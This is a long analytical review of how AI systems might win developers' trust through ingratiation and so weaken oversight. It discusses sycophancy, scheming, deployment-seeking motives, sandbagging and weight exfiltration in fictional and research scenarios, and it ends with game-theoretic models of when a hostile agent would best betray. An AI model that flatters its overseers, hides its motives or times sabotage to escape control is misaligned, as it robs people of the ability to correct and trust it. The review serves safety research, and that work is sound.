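# Ingratiation as a route for AI systems to gain influence over their developers

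## What the worry is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Ingratiation is behaviour that gains influence over a person by winning their liking or approval. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have mostly worried about systems that resist their developers by deceiving them, sabotaging a replacement or copying themselves elsewhere. Ingratiation would be a less noticeable way to gain power. If a system pleased its developers, they might come to trust it, and so give it more autonomy and supervise it less strictly, without its ever disobeying anyone.

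Suppose an AI company gives a research team an agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. The agent writes code and runs experiments, and at first two engineers read every change it proposes. It is pleasant to work with. It thanks people for corrections, finds merit in their designs, tidies files without being asked, and is usually right. After three months, only one engineer reads the changes, and after six, the team accepts small ones unread. When the security staff ask why the agent needs access to the machines on which the company trains its next model, the team's manager argues warmly for the access because the agent has never let the team down, though the agent never asked for it.

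Nothing in this story is necessarily wrong. *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing* (2024) describes a similar path for new members of human teams, who first practice under close monitoring and then receive less oversight over time. It explains this progression as a way to limit the harm from misplaced trust. A company that forever checked every line from its best agent would get little use out of it. But the team cannot easily tell whether the agent has earned the trust it receives.

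Safety researchers have begun to treat this possibility as a distinct risk. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an AI system inside a company builds credibility through useful safety research, then uses its record to obtain wider access. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) lists among its risks a model that builds trust with decision-makers in order to loosen its constraints. Neither paper documents such a case inside a company.

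### Jones's theory of ingratiation

The social psychologist Edward E. Jones founded the study of ingratiation with a 1964 book. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes its best-known definition: "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about the attractiveness of the actor's personal qualities. Jones also gave a broader definition, covering any social behaviour designed to make the actor more attractive to the target, but recognised that it included much ordinary sociability. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, explains that "illicitly" refers to the ingratiator's concealed further aim, which the merely sociable person lacks. The ingratiator appears to accept the usual terms of an exchange while seeking a benefit that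 those terms would not give him.

Even an ordinary act can be ingratiation, depending on its motive. In Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, helping a friend study for an exam counts as ingratiation if the helper wants to borrow the friend's car, but not otherwise. But Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without being aware of it, and that neither party has much reason to look closely, because both come away feeling good. The motives of AI systems, if they have any, are even harder to establish, so it is more useful to define ingratiation by its effect and treat motive as a separate question.

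Some of Vonk's examples concern supervision. Enslaved Black people sometimes acted subserviently towards white authority figures to get lighter treatment, hoping that their overseers would eventually watch them less closely and that they could escape. An ambitious employee may likewise appear servile and unthreatening until he can take his superior's place. The enslaved people were fully justified in doing this. Jones's term "illicit" refers to concealment, not to whether ingratiation is morally wrong.

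*Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings* (Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton, 2004) traces four workplace ingratiation tactics to Jones and his later collaborator Wortman. A language model can produce a counterpart to each.

| Tactic | Among people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Expressing a high opinion of the target | Calling an engineer's plan elegant and passing over its flaws |
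| Agreement | Voicing the target's opinions as one's own | Adopting the hypothesis implied by a question, or giving way when a reviewer objects |
| Favours | Doing an unrequested task, which leaves the target in debt | Fixing a neighbouring fault, or drafting the report nobody wanted to write |
| Self-presentation | Describing oneself so as to seem likeable or able | Describing its own work as careful and well tested, or confessing a small fault and so seeming candid |

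Favours are difficult to count as ingratiation in a model, because the company built the model to be helpful. A model that occasionally objects may still be ingratiating. According to ingratiation theory, as Hamilton sets it out, agreement works best on a more powerful target when the actor sometimes disagrees, mildly and on minor points. Randall Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), which pooled earlier studies, found that ingratiation among people had a small effect on performance ratings and a stronger one on liking.

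### How approval enters training

Developers shape a language model's behaviour by training it rather than writing it by hand. Ajeya Cotra (2021) describes the process in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a person or an automated process, gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to increase the reward it would have got, and the cycle repeats millions or billions of times. When people do the grading, the reward depends on how useful the model's actions *seem* to them, so behaviour that only looks good earns the same score as behaviour that is also good, unless the grader can tell the difference.

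According to Hamilton, Jones and his colleagues found that subordinates turned to ingratiation when they lacked the skill for a task or could not tell how their superior would judge it. Training can produce something similar without any motive on the model's part. If a grader cannot check a long proof or a subtle piece of code, then tone, confidence and agreement with the grader's view can influence the score more.

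One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a person beyond what the facts support. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) based a measurement of sycophancy on Jones's theory. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models each judged the posts as accounts of a third person's conduct, then replied to the same posts as if the user had written them. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgments disappeared when the model addressed the user directly. Shifts in the opposite direction were much rarer.

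Some of that gap may come from the study's method. The researchers asked for an evaluation in the third-person version but only supplied the post in the other. They also counted any reply that did not imply wrongdoing as a favourable verdict, so a model that offered sympathy but no verdict was counted as having changed its mind. Withholding criticism is still a way of pleasing someone, and if an engineer needs to hear that an experiment is flawed, silence could do as much damage as praise. But quarrels among friends and relatives are very different from code reviews, and the study does not establish that models treat their developers in the same way.

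Sycophancy is a pattern of behaviour, whatever its cause. Reward-seeking is narrower, and means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where developers or users want something else. Whether training produces models that do this is an experimental question.

### Who decides what a model may do

An overseer is anyone, human or AI, whose judgment affects what a model may do. Companies divide the work differently, but some roles are common. Raters score answers during training. Evaluators test a finished model and report on its abilities and faults. Engineers give an agent its tasks and passwords and choose how much of its output to read. Safety staff set up monitoring and investigate what it flags. Managers weigh all this when they decide whether to release a model or withdraw it. This report is concerned with oversight decisions, which are choices about a model's permissions,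 monitoring, retraining, release or retirement.

Dassanayake and colleagues observe that employees remain the ultimate decision-makers when a company uses a model internally, which is why influence over them would be worth having. But those employees rely partly on judgments made by models. Kumarage and colleagues call the use of existing models to evaluate their successors standard practice. An automated judge that developers trained on human ratings may well have picked up human preferences for a confident and agreeable manner, even though it has no vanity to flatter.

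Two terms from research on automation help describe how such judgments go wrong. Automation bias is the habit of accepting an output, or missing its errors, because it came from an automated system. Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system for a task and how reliable the system is at that task. A team that is right to rely on its agent for routine code may be badly wrong to rely on it to judge whether the next model is safe.

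Calibrating trust well can mean lowering it as well as raising it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) treats appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the goal of design, and points out that a language model can sound confident and warm whether or not it has demonstrated competence. Rapport can still be useful. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that people may be more receptive to sound arguments from someone they trust, but that the same trust leaves them open to manipulation.

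Automation bias and sycophancy could also reinforce each other. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a modelling study of AI assistants and changing human values, describes a "trust trap" in which users come to trust an assistant that closely fits them, rely on it more, and so give it influence. To stay in control, people need both the power to override the system and the ability to see when they should. Automation bias and sycophancy may both weaken that ability while leaving the formal power to override intact. The engineers in the example could stop their agent at any moment, but they are no longer in the habit of looking for reasons to do so.

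### Three explanations of the same conduct

At least three explanations fit the agent's pleasant manner and its good record.

- **Strategic ingratiation.** The system pleases people as a means to some further goal of its own, such as wider access or freedom from retraining.
- **Selected pleasing.** Training or market choice has favoured pleasing behaviour, and no further goal lies behind it. Graders preferred agreeable answers, or customers preferred agreeable products, and the developers kept what people liked.
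- **Plain good work.** The agent is useful and accurate, people like it for that reason, and it deserves the trust it gets on the tasks where it has proved itself.

Cotra illustrated a similar distinction with the story of an eight-year-old who inherits a vast company and must hire an adult to run it. "Saints" want to help the child, "sycophants" do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and "schemers" want to take the company for themselves. All three could pass any interview the child could devise. Cotra's categories don't match the ones here exactly, because Cotra's sycophants actively pursue approval, while selected pleasing doesn't require a system to pursue anything. A real model's behavior may also need different explanations in different situations. For example, an agent may do honest, excellent work on code and still slant its opinion of a manager's research plan.

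The boundary between influence that is acceptable and influence that is not would be hard to draw even with perfect knowledge of the model. Researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records. But the more immediate difficulty is evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how little an ordinary work record can do to separate a strategic system from a good one:

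odds after = odds before × P(record, if strategic) ÷ P(record, if good work)

If a strategic system would behave well for as long as that served its purpose, a clean record is about as likely from it as from a well-motivated system, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. A team that started with odds of 1 to 50 for strategic ingratiation should still put them at about 1 to 50 after six months without an incident. The record cannot settle the system's motive, but it is strong evidence against incompetence and against a strategic system too clumsy or impatient to wait.

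Selected pleasing is easier to distinguish from good work, at least in principle, because its errors should lean towards what the overseer hoped to hear. But someone has to check the answers independently to see that lean, and the team in the example had stopped checking. Experiments by Jones and his colleagues, which Hamilton summarises, found bystanders more sensitive than targets to an ingratiator's insincerity. An outsider might therefore do better than the team, although an outsider also sees only conduct.

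Deliberate comparisons, like the one Li and colleagues made, are more informative than observation because they hold the content fixed and change only whom the answer might please. A difference between the two answers would be evidence of people-pleasing, but it would not show whether the model had a goal in doing so. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret if the model recognised the test, because such recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can change how a model behaves.

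### The five links

For ingratiation to become a serious danger at an AI company, five things have to happen.

1. **Models come to please their overseers.** Flattering the public is not enough. The behaviour has to reach the people, or the automated judges, whose decisions govern the model.
2. **Pleasing raises trust beyond what reliability warrants.** Trust that merely keeps pace with accurate work is good calibration.
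3. **That trust changes oversight decisions.** An engineer who is fond of the agent and still reads every change has given nothing away.
4. **The slack leads to serious harm.** A strategic system might use its new access to corrupt the training of its successor. A system with no goals beyond the task could do harm as well, for instance by reporting that a dangerous model had passed its safety tests because the team plainly hoped it would.
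5. **The company does not notice in time.** Audits, incidents or a sceptical colleague might otherwise restore the checks before the damage is done.

None of the five requires strategic ingratiation, but it would make the fourth much worse, because a system with its own purposes could wait to misbehave until supervision was weakest.

The evidence for each link has to be judged separately, because support for one link is weak support for the next. An experiment in which a chatbot's compliments make volunteers like it more supports the second link, but it is weak evidence about whether a security engineer would give an AI system a password. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole sequence would occur about 3 times in 100. The real odds may be very different from one link to the next. In particular, the fifth link becomes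 more likely once the third holds, because a company that has stopped checking an agent's work has lost one of its best ways to discover that it should have kept checking.

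## Arguments for and against the threat

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains an early version of the argument that a dangerous AI system would begin by being agreeable. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, treats training as a search through a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, that keeps whichever score well. Once models understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal, some of these policies may seek influence. Developers give influence to systems that do well in training, so these policies would try to do well and would score well too. Developers could not tell such a policy from one that simply wants to do the task by looking at the score alone.

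If developers give responsibility only to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. A careless test of niceness may do more harm than good, since an influence-seeker would put its effort into passing. Christiano therefore expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look innocuous at first. They might offer reasonable policy advice so that people consult them more widely, or try to make people feel happy. They would behave well while it served their interests, but would have little reason to go on cooperating once society depended so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Similarly, in Joel Sobel's economic model of reputation, a hostile adviser gives honest advice until one betrayal is worth the loss of credibility.

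Christiano's post is mostly about whole economies, though he adds that if AI advanced fast enough, the same problems would arise inside an AI lab. The post also uses "influence" more broadly than social psychology does. One commenter complained that a *Vox* article had misread the post as being about skill at persuading people, when its point was that patterns which expand their own power and numbers tend to survive selection. So the argument predicts pleasing behaviour only where pleasing people brings a system more power. At a company that set permissions strictly by test results, it would predict good test results and perhaps no effort to please people.

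Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many goals would give a system reason to seek influence, and few of them match the intended goal. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking was sophisticated enough to earn a good score. He did not expect this protection to last. If a more capable system had a slightly wrong idea of its goal, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

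### When good behaviour would serve a hidden goal

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith describes what the strategic version of this threat would require. He uses "schemer" for a system that tries to score well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a system would need situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It would also need a goal that extends beyond the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to do well. Finally, it would have to judge that scoring well now was a good way to gain power to pursue that goal. Strategic ingratiation has much the same requirements, except that the system seeks its overseers' approval as well as reward.

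Carlsmith expects situational awareness by default in systems that do real-world tasks while connected to the internet, but is much less sure of the other two conditions. A schemer's goal has to survive training that keeps altering the model. He compares this to stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine attached to your brain constantly rewires it to stack bricks better. By the end, you might care mainly about bricks. An AI with the schemer's goal also has to gain real power eventually. If GPT-8 can escape human control but GPT-6 is too weak to, GPT-6 has to shape GPT-7's values and GPT-7 has to shape GPT-8's, and the plan can fail at either step.

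The main argument for expecting schemers is that a very wide range of long-term goals could motivate good performance in training, whereas the goals that would produce it without scheming are much more specific. Carlsmith does not take this difference at face value, because training may favour one kind of model however few versions of it there are, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose it even where Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one. Schemers also have to spend effort reasoning about their long-term plans, which may reduce their reward. Weighing these arguments, his gut estimate was about a 25% chance of scheming for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied tasks. The estimate covers only strategic ingratiation. Carlsmith expects that, by default, advanced models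 trained on careless human feedback will seem better aligned than they are, whether or not they are schemers.

Several philosophers have questioned whether AI systems would pursue power just because it is useful. David Thorstad writes that money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power. He finds neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems strong enough to show this. He adds that language models understand morality quite well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research,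 it refused and gave the right reasons. The refusal is weak evidence, since a scheming model would have given the same answer.

Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the fourth link, where slack in oversight turns into serious harm, than against the first three. He readily admits to wanting a monthly salary, and winning an engineer's goodwill is more like earning a salary than robbing a bank, so it could be worthwhile even for a system with quite modest ambitions. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related objection, that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies that for many open-ended goals it would.

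Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that there is some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but that it may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its ultimate goals. The idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent with access to one code repository is far from that. If Tarsney is right, the case for expecting power-seeking gets stronger as a company extends its trust, and the behaviour of a tightly restricted agent is a poor guide to what it would do later. It is also unclear whether training produces the long-term goals that power-seeking requires. Google DeepMind researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they were most uncertain about this factor. They had seen training produce unintended goals, but not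 yet long-term ones.

### A system that wants to be deployed

A system might have a reason to please its developers even without a long-term goal. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen describes a family of AI systems that try to do well in training and selection for its own sake. The family includes the reward-seeker and the "deployment influence-seeker". The latter aims to be the system that does the work once the company deploys a model, and will give up reward if that helps. Because an oversight decision determines whether it gets that role, it has perhaps the plainest motive for strategic ingratiation of any system in this literature.

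Mallen thinks this motive is about as plausible as reward-seeking, because it is simple and applies in every context. A schemer also has to reason that pleasing the developers serves its real goal. That reasoning may fade during training if the model never uses it, leaving a system that still wants to be selected, but no longer as a means to that goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, states the underlying rule that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the actions it leads to give that pattern influence in deployment.

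What Mallen calls an honest test would distinguish the two motives. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated computer system, and watch what it does. A reward-seeker should give itself the maximum reward, even though the developers will then hesitate to deploy it, while an influence-seeker should decline so that its motive stays hidden. An appendix also mentions a system that above all wants things to look good to the developer, so that nobody ever sees a reason to fix it, which is close to ingratiation as a goal in its own right.

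Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, argues that most fitness-seeking systems seem too short-sighted and selfish to build up trust. Many copies of a model run at once, and a reward-seeking copy cares only about the reward for its own task. It would report another copy's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so, and it would have no motive to win the staff's confidence so that another copy could have access months later. Many such systems would also be easy to satisfy, so developers could give them most of what they want. These points make strategic ingratiation less likely at the first link and deliberate harm less likely at the fourth.

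The objection that individual copies of an AI may lack long-term ambitions doesn't rule out ingratiation produced by training. If training has made every copy agreeable, goodwill will accumulate even if no copy plans for the future, because companies usually trust a model as a whole rather than a single copy. Mallen argues that copies could also acquire a motive to seek influence. A copy working on a very ambitious task might adopt an ambitious aim and pass it to others through shared memory files or message channels, and this might need to happen only once. An outsider, human or AI, could also persuade an easily satisfied system to help by promising it a reward. The objection applies least to the deployment influence-seeker, whose goal is to stay in use. It might hide other copies' misconduct if exposure would lead the company to withdraw the whole model. Even so, Mallen is not convinced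 that this goal is ambitious enough to make the system disempower humanity, and he calls the analysis speculative.

### From credibility to access

Dassanayake and colleagues apply the argument inside the company, imagining a system that already has a goal its developers would reject. Once its safety research has earned it credibility, it asks for broader access, saying this would speed up safety breakthroughs. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it warns that delay could mean preventable suffering and asks, "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" It learns from past conversations what persuades each person, and builds an informal network of supporters who believe they are advancing safety. Eventually researchers give it access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, supposedly so it can look for vulnerabilities. It could then alter the weights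 or copy them out.

The same paper also covers blackmail and bribery, and mainly aims to provide a framework for assuring that such attacks will fail. But ingratiation might be hard to stop because, as the paper notes, steering a decision through persuasion or omission can look just like helpful assistance. The scenario is an illustration, and Dassanayake and colleagues thought that the systems of 2025 probably could not sustain such a campaign. They noted that nobody had yet tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight. They expect attempts to succeed against an unprepared company, but base this largely on persuasion experiments with people outside AI companies and on the reputation of staff as the weak point in computer security.

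An agent may also not know whom to please. It might see a code repository and a task description but not know who approves releases or reads the monitoring reports. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude often has limited context and may not know what oversight is already under way. This lack of knowledge weakens the first link, because flattery has to reach the people who matter, and the third, because it has to affect the right decision. Agents that can read a company's messages and documents would know more. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore want companies to measure how much a model understands about their organisation and the privileges of their staff. A system that pleases everyone doesn't need this knowledge, because people at many levels of a company use its internal models, and it will please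 the decision-makers among them.

Developers want AI systems they can trust, and a system that earns this trust through good work has not gained influence through ingratiation. Anthropic compares healthy reliance on an AI to reliance on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can trust without checking every statement.

This objection is much weaker for work that people cannot check, where they most need to trust the system and have the least evidence that they should. Even a record of true statements does not rule out manipulation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing what to disclose, even when every disclosed fact is true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws together studies of users and programmers, and suggests that interactions people find helpful or satisfying can still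 weaken the independence and scepticism that oversight requires. That could happen even if the system did not intend it.

### Appeals to AI welfare

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe how employees might champion a system in good faith. The system could persuade them that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, and that its interests require lifting its current restrictions. This would strengthen the third link, because these employees would press for access themselves, as the manager did for the agent that had never let the team down.

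They take no position on whether such claims would be true, which does not depend on whether the claims could be misused. Carlsmith sets the question aside with evident discomfort, because he thinks the systems he discusses might well be moral patients, whom people could not treat however they liked. A true claim can still be used to gain influence, and a system with bad intentions could make a sound argument. But the claim that a system's interests count and the claim that the company should therefore stop monitoring it each need their own support. The second does not follow from the first, any more than an employee's rights rule out an audit. A company can investigate its models' welfare seriously and still decide their access on other evidence.

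### From misplaced trust to catastrophe

Wider access is the most direct path to serious harm. Anthropic noted on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that developers increasingly use models as coding and research agents, and that an agent with broad permissions to edit code, run experiments and communicate with researchers may have the opportunity to interfere with the development process. An agent that copied its weights to an outside server would be beyond the company's control. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest it could then replicate across the internet, amass resources and use cyberattacks or biological weapons.

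An AI system could also gain influence more slowly, by changing the company's habits. As a trusted adviser, it could describe rigorous testing as excessive caution, or exaggerate the pressure from competitors, until staff came to regard risk-taking as normal. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this harder to reverse than a technical fault. A company can patch its software, but it relies on the same people whose values have drifted to notice the problem.

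The company might also hand over safety work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt discusses "full deference", in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects competition to put developers who don't defer at a growing disadvantage. If they could not gain more time, he thinks deferring in a rush would probably be their best option, though he calls the risks huge. The systems would have to be free of scheming and work faithfully on problems where people cannot check the results. If developers wrongly judged that the systems met these conditions, they would have no reliable way left to control them.

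AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, describes such a misjudgment. Its Agent-4 does most of its tasks as instructed but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 then wins autonomy from an oversight committee by arranging evidence that reassures the members, and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would feel its loss like that of a best friend. The forecasters think the story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. But the story assumes the hidden goal that the arguments above leave in doubt.

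Mallen describes a handover that goes wrong without one. AI systems that try to do well only where someone might check their work would produce safety research that looks impressive but has little substance, which he likens to a Potemkin village. Research on making models more capable would suffer less, because experiments and benchmarks show fairly quickly whether it has worked. A company could then press ahead, confident in inadequate safety plans. Of all the routes to the fourth link, this one requires the fewest assumptions about the AI system, and it fits selected pleasing well.

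### Would the company notice?

Many misaligned systems would probably reveal their misalignment. Mallen expects this especially of reward-seekers, because they cannot wait for a better opportunity and often have no reason to avoid being caught later. Developers would see models cheating on tests in new ways or making brazen attempts to rescue a failing task. That would break the fifth link while the systems were still too weak to do much harm. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* raises a similar hope for strategic systems. Such a model might plan to do its six-month tasks safely, then betray its developers once they let it create its successor. It would have to reason its way to that plan, and developers might be able to detect the reasoning.

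Mallen grants that developers will notice some misconduct, but doubts that this will be enough. A company that finds misconduct will be tempted to train against it until the signs disappear, because the alternatives are to release a visibly misaligned model or lose ground to competitors. This training removes crude cheating, but it also favours systems that misbehave only where nobody will see, including the deployment influence-seeker. Christiano raised a related concern that a society that promptly fixed every small failure might never get a warning large enough to make it change course.

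Staff may also disagree about what they have seen. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter imagined Anthropic catching Claude in a lie. Claude could explain that it had lied to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and some employees would accept this, so the company would not conclude that its methods were failing. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had trained the model simply to obey, there would be a clearer standard for people to unite behind. In *AI 2027*, the company finds evidence against Agent-4. The model does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it may have been holding back, and probes of its internal workings keep raising alarms. But each sign has a possible innocent explanation, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4.

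## Formal models of trust won by good behaviour

Economists have long studied a similar problem among people. An investor relies on a broker, or a minister on an expert, without knowing what the other wants, and has to judge by conduct. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can describe such relationships exactly. Economists specify what each party knows and wants, then work out what each would do if it pursued its interests well. The results apply to any agent that meets the assumptions, human or not, but the mathematics cannot show whether a particular AI system meets them.

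### An enemy who gives good service

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a decision-maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy with opposite interests. An enemy would make the same promises as a friend, so the adviser can show reliability only through actions. Sobel found that this gives people a reason to behave reliably, because an adviser who keeps providing accurate information or useful services becomes credible. Credibility is valuable enough that long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, but at some point an enemy gains more by exploiting it than by preserving it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises Sobel's game and a later version by Bénabou and Laroque by saying that a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation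 and sometimes lies to exploit it.

In a constructed example with two tasks, a supervisor believes with probability 0.8 that an AI agent is friendly. The first task has stakes of 1 and the second has stakes of 10. A hostile agent that sabotages a task gains that task's stakes, but the supervisor always finds out afterwards and never uses the agent again. Sabotaging the first task would therefore gain the agent 1 but lose it the chance to gain 10 from the second. It does the first task well, as a friendly agent would, so the supervisor's belief stays at 0.8.

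Now suppose that a hostile agent would have failed the first task half the time, perhaps because it doubted that the second task would ever come. A good result is then twice as likely from a friendly agent, and Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

The good result doubled the odds that the agent is friendly, from 4:1 to 8:1. The supervisor learned something from it only because a hostile agent might have failed to produce it.

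Whether those odds are good enough depends on the next task. At 4 to 1, the supervisor should go ahead if the harm from sabotage would be less than four times the benefit of good work. That may well be true of routine code, but it is unlikely to be true of access to the machines that train the company's next model, where even 8 to 1 could be far too low.

The example gives the hostile agent a lasting aim, but Carlsmith noted that training may not produce one. The agent must also recognise when the stakes are larger. If it cannot tell which task is important, it may strike too early or never.

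The example also assumes that the supervisor sees how every task turned out. In safety research, nobody may know for months whether a result was right, so an agent could cheat and keep its reputation. Accidental failures make cheating even harder to detect. Suppose a friendly agent fails one task in ten by accident, while a hostile one fails half of them. A single failure then lowers the supervisor's belief that the agent is friendly from 0.8 to about 0.44, a serious loss of trust but far from proof of hostility. An agent that makes many innocent mistakes can therefore more easily pass off a deliberate failure as an accident.

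### What a clean record can prove

A company can learn something about an agent's ability from its long record of good work. *Good Lies* (2019), which models a decision-maker who consults experts, separates evidence about ability from evidence about motives. If all the experts tell the truth, the decision-maker learns how able they are but nothing about their bias. If some of them misreport, she can learn about bias too. Truthful advice therefore improves her current decisions but can worsen her later choices about whom to rely on. Some lying may leave her better off overall, provided that biased experts do most of it and she cares enough about future decisions.

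A record of good behaviour that justifies giving an agent more of the same work may not justify giving it a job where a hostile system would have much more to gain. The earlier work may have given the agent no occasion to reveal its motives.

Sobel assumed that a friendly adviser tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption and found that even a well-meaning adviser may lie to protect its reputation. In Morris's game, the decision-maker faces a question with two equally likely answers. A good adviser shares her interests, while a bad one always wants to push her toward the same answer. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent whether the company can safely drop a monitoring rule. The agent's information is right 90% of the time, and the manager is 80% sure that the agent is good. A bad agent would always recommend dropping the rule. If the agent recommends dropping it, the manager's belief that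 this is safe is about 0.77 under Morris's formula, compared with 0.9 if she trusted the agent completely.

A good agent that expects to give more advice wants to be believed more fully next time. But recommending that the company drop the rule lowers its reputation, even if the advice later proves correct, because bad agents make that recommendation more often. The agent therefore has a reason to defend a rule it thinks is useless. Morris shows that if the agent cares enough about its future influence, its advice carries no information, and the manager doesn't learn what both of them wanted her to know.

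An AI agent that supports every restriction on itself and never asks for more freedom might therefore be harmless, or hostile and patient, or well-meaning and careful about how it sounds. Morris does not conclude that decision-makers should ignore reputation, because concern for reputation also makes bad advisers slant their advice less and may help reveal who they are. Depending on the model's parameters, these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

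### Starting with small stakes

People often begin relationships with small tasks, even though good behaviour on them reveals little about motives, partly because small stakes limit the damage if trust turns out to be misplaced. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* gives another reason. It models a three-period game in which a principal, who delegates work, does not know whether the agent is good or bad. If the stakes start high enough, the agent has no reason to protect its reputation, since nothing later will be worth as much. The principal does best by starting small and raising the stakes gradually, so that the agent always has something to lose.

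*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reached a similar result in a game where the party with hidden motives receives information and then acts on it, much like an AI agent that researchers brief and then leave to work on their code. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes should rise over time, because the prospect of more important work later keeps that party behaving well. The larger the conflict, the lower the stakes should start and the faster they should grow.

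This arrangement encourages good behaviour by leaving the highest stakes until the last period, when a biased party has no future to protect. Neither side in the game of Atakan and colleagues would prefer an arrangement that exposed the biased party at the start, because the better-informed side gains from communicating even with someone biased. A company with a hostile AI system, however, would surely prefer to find out. The players in the game also add up their gains and losses over all the periods, and the count continues after a bad period, however large the loss. But if an AI agent could copy its weights to an outside server, a single betrayal might be irreversible.

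Small stakes can also help to expose bad partners. *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses a partnership in which each side is unsure of the other. In the best equilibria, the partners start with small stakes and raise them over time, and good and bad types separate quickly. Good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. The quick separation contrasts with the outcome under a strong form of renegotiation. This suggests that a schedule for raising the stakes works better if the parties cannot keep revising it, and a team that widens an AI agent's access whenever it feels comfortable has no such schedule.

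How quickly the stakes rise also matters, as another constructed example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance after each task that the company replaces the agent with a system that does not share its aims. The agent loses nothing by doing good work, but it can sabotage only once. Waiting for the next task is worthwhile if 0.8 times that task's stakes exceeds the current stakes, so the stakes must grow by more than 25%. A jump from 1 to 10 makes waiting worthwhile. If the stakes grew by 20% each time, a hostile agent would do best to sabotage the first task, when it could do the least harm, and the company would need thirteen increases to get from 1 to above 10.

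A company may not be able to design such a schedule. The stakes that matter are the ones the agent perceives, and it might value control of its own weights vastly more than anything it could gain earlier. The last step would then be a large jump in stakes, however gradually the company had extended access before it. An agent that expected its successors to share its aims would also have little to fear from replacement, so it could wait.

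### Why subordinates agree

Even a subordinate with no hostile intent may tell a superior what the superior wants to hear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a firm can create this behaviour by trying to motivate its workers. The firm wants them to investigate questions carefully but has no objective measure of how well they do it, so it bases their pay on a supervisor's opinion. The supervisor can judge a report by comparing it with what he already knows, since careful work should agree with good information more often than guesswork does. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages effort, but it also encourages workers to find out what the supervisor thinks and report that.

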